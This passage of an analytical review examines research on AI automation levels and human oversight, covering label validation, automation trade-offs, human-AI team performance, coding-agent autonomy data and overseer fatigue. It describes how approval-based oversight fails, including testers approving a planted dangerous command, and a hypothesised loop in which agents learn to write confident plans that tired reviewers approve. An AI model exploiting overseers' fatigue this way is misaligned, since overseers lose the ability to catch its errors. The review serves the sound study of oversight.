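Two cases suggest that raters would disagree. Accounts of the Uber crash in Tempe put the same car at both Level 3 and Level 4, and the American Medical Association had to revise its definitions because applicants and reviewers were unsure where the boundaries lay. A basic test would need few resources. A researcher could give ten people the logs and settings of 50 real arrangements, have each person classify them alone, and publish the results.

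### How the Stanford study checked its labels

In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a language model assigned all the labels and the researchers never saw the conversations, so the accuracy of the labels matters a great deal. The study used 17 sets of labels, such as the stakes of a task or the person's agency. To develop each set, the researchers hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a separate collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared their labels with those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

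At first the model was right only 56% of the time. The researchers studied the disagreements, sharpened the definitions and revised the model's instructions until it reached 100% on the same conversations.

This is a sensible way to find unclear instructions, but the 100% doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new conversations. The instructions were revised and retested on the same ten conversations, so they may fit the peculiarities of those ten.

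Testing on ten fresh conversations would have been fairer, but still weak. A model that is right 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of labelling all ten correctly, so across 17 sets of labels, one might well pass by luck. The researchers could have set aside a few hundred WildChat conversations, had two people label them separately, and tested the final instructions on them once. That would have measured both the model's accuracy and the raters' agreement, although people may use Claude differently from the chatbots in WildChat.

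The researchers also checked whether the labels distinguished between conversations. On a larger WildChat sample, they calculated a measure of spread that is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly distributed. The stakes labels scored 0.75, so the model wasn't calling everything "operational". But a model that chose labels at random would have scored close to 1, so a high score is weak evidence of accuracy.

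Conversation length is better evidence because it is a count of turns, not a model's judgement. Conversations in the highest-stakes tier were almost twice as long as those in the lowest, so the tiers probably reflect a real difference between conversations. But longer conversations may just have given the model more material that looked serious.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared a model's labels with independent records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code showed code changes in the software's automatic logs. This is a stronger check because the logs don't depend on how the model read the conversation. However, logs can confirm only some kinds of label, since they can show that someone changed a file but not whether that person understood the change.

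### Does more automation make failures worse?

The best-known prediction about levels of automation is that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, where the tallest fall hardest. ("DOA" is short for degree of automation.)

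The evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how well this ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 while the automation was working and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. More automation also tended to reduce *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening, though this result was less consistent across experiments.

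The trade-off was much sharper where automation went from analysing information to helping choose an action. Experiments that crossed this boundary had averages of 0.68 and −0.90, though these rest on at most six experiments, so the exact numbers don't mean much. A plausible explanation is that someone who has to choose each action keeps track of the situation and is therefore readier to take over.

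If the boundary is real, it supports Parasuraman and colleagues' decision to rate analysing and deciding separately, because a single level for the whole system wouldn't show where the problems start. In Liu and Liu's medical scheme, the boundary would fall between A0, where the software shows information, and A1, where it recommends a dose. The two boundaries they treat as most important come later, when the software prepares a prescription and when it sends one without approval. A hospital that focused only on those two might miss an earlier loss of awareness.

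Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks, so the results may not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with more automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

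Wickens and his co-authors replied that this wasn't a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer that supported the crews never did, so it's hardly surprising that better computer support didn't make crews worse at dealing with the valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and its test of awareness covered which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings suggested that they did feel less involved with more automation. With so few crews, the study might also have missed a real effect.

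The first objection is convincing. Testing whether drivers with automated steering can deal with a burst tyre doesn't show what happens when the steering switches off. But a flawed test of professionals doesn't make experiments on students good evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier called for research outside the laboratory, partly because they consider complex systems essentially unpredictable. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, but it's a good reason to test an important arrangement where people will use it.

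The evidence on driving is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation and others that found little difference from manual driving. Generative AI use differs even more from the original experiments. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (Pak and colleagues, 2026) notes that those experiments covered trained operators doing limited tasks, while nearly a billion mostly untrained people now use generative AI for almost anything. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effects found in those experiments will persist, grow or change.

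### Are people and AI better together?

Many frameworks have a middle class for work shared between a person and an AI. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether sharing work combines the strengths of both. They compared each combination of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone.

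On average, a person and an AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, although they usually beat the person alone. The combination outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions and better on creative work.

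The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. If the pattern still holds, losses should have become more common as AI became better than people at more tasks. That would be a problem for the Human Agency Scale, because a rater can't know that its middle level applies without testing whether a person and an agent do better together than either does alone.

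Newer evidence comes mostly from real work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. It sorts the sessions by how much of the code added to the project was written by the agent, and calls a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of it. A program can count lines of code, so this classification doesn't depend on human judgement.

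| | Human-only coding | Collaborative coding | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Median cost of the agent per 100 lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median time per 100 lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

Collaborative sessions were the cheapest and the fastest. An automatic scan found about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as in collaborative code. Collaborative code was therefore only slightly less secure than human code. The classes do seem to predict cost, speed and security, which matter to software companies.

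The classes may not predict what would happen if a developer switched from one to another, though. Developers chose how to work, and someone building a quick prototype may both leave all the coding to the agent and care less about security. The researchers adjusted the cost comparison for the kind of request and project, but couldn't account for every difference. Even in "human-only" sessions, people used the agent to explain code or find faults, so the study has no group working without AI and can't directly update the 2024 meta-analysis. The participants were also early adopters working on public projects.

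### What users of coding agents do

In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched off these approvals entirely in about 20% of their sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A rater who relied on the default to classify the user as in charge of every step would therefore have been wrong about a large share of experienced users' work. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most users in place of individual approvals, so that classification is now wrong for many beginners as well.

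Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed, remarking that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

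Both descriptions fit the figures, since even experienced users let 91% of turns run without interruption. In about a third of interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so a rise in interruptions may partly reflect impatience.

Baumann and colleagues provide an independent comparison, although about 69% of their data also comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they objected to what it had done, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three ways of overseeing an agent: steering it, monitoring it as it works, and auditing the result afterwards. Developers seem to audit much more than they monitor. Auditing works for code that can wait for a review, but it is too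 late if the agent has already deleted a database.

A single autonomy level also hides how people and agents divide decisions. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Averaging the two figures to 45% would wrongly suggest that people and agents split both kinds of decision about equally.

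Users who knew the subject better recovered from trouble more often. When a session ran into errors or failed tests, users whom a model rated as novices in the subject achieved at least partial success 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for those it rated as experts. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, while more knowledgeable users did so in 5% to 7%. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript and may have taken a smooth session as a sign of expertise. Even so, two people using the same agent with the same settings can differ greatly in how well they take over when it fails.

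Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue from earlier research and product marketing that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million individual agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. Automatic checks on whether a system was running scored higher for autonomy than retrieving patients' medical records (8.0 versus 3.2) but lower for risk (1.1 versus 4.4).

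The two findings are compatible because giving an agent more freedom on the same task probably increases the risk, but people tend to give the most freedom on tasks where little can go wrong, as they did in the Stanford study. Anthropic's ratings have their own weakness, since the model saw each action in isolation and couldn't tell whether a person reviewed it later.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

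Frameworks that assign a person to oversee an AI usually assume that the person can do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with agents and overseeing them makes people worse at oversight.

The argument is that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, while the user also has her own job to do. She receives so many requests that approving them becomes a habit. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice and gradually loses the skill and awareness needed to spot mistakes. She is therefore least prepared for the rare, difficult case in which her judgement matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this last problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

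Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could also affect the agents. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, an agent may learn to write confident plans that tired people approve quickly. They present this as a potential feedback loop that researchers have not observed in full.

The evidence they cite varies in quality. In the most relevant study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies report people losing skills or vigilance after long use of automation. Early evidence also suggests that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that they would miss an agent's mistakes. Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. In *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on oversight of coding agents,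 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Their worries deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't measure any actual loss of understanding.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and swapped one approval request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

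Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, because it wanted to replace approvals with its automated check, which blocked far more of the commands. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The exact rate could therefore be quite different in ordinary work. The decline might have occurred partly because people who click quickly get through more requests. But even if the true rate were three times as high, most people would still have approved a dangerous command, and an arrangement that relied on their approval would have been much less safe than its class suggested.

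This experiment is good evidence that approvals often fail and fairly good evidence that attention fades within hours. It doesn't show that people lose their skills over months, which is the more alarming claim. The difference matters because a break may restore someone's attention but won't bring back a forgotten skill. To test the longer-term claim, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and regularly measure how many serious mistakes they catch.

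Other evidence suggests that users are still paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate may be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe, and the rejected plans show that users will refuse when they have something substantial to judge. Users also interrupt more as they gain experience, and developers object in almost half of all turns, which is hard to reconcile with a simple decline in attention. However, people mostly object to faults they can see, so these figures don't measure how many hidden faults they miss.

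Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a complicated plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The coding data suggest that people are adapting, by moving from approving actions to interrupting the agent and reviewing its work later. This does not establish that the new habits catch enough errors, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right that nobody should assume they do.

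They partly accept a second objection, that better tools and more transparency would solve the problem. But explanations help only people with the attention and knowledge to use them, and in several experiments explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this hasn't happened yet and that current laws and safety policies still depend on human overseers.

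Their remedies include having people record their own decision before seeing the agent's, rotating staff, and regularly having people do the work without AI. Agents could also ask for approval at better times. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 developers preferred to check in at important milestones, which fits the greater care users take with plans.

The most useful remedy for anyone classifying arrangements is to plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches. The shop could add 20 false invoices to a month's payments and block any money from going out on them. If the clerk catches 14 of the 20 in January but only 6 of 20 in June, the arrangement has become much less safe, even though she still approves every payment and the autonomy level hasn't changed.

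Mitchell and her co-authors warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. If the shop punished the clerk for missing false invoices, she would have good reason to learn what the planted ones look like, which wouldn't help her recognise real fraud.
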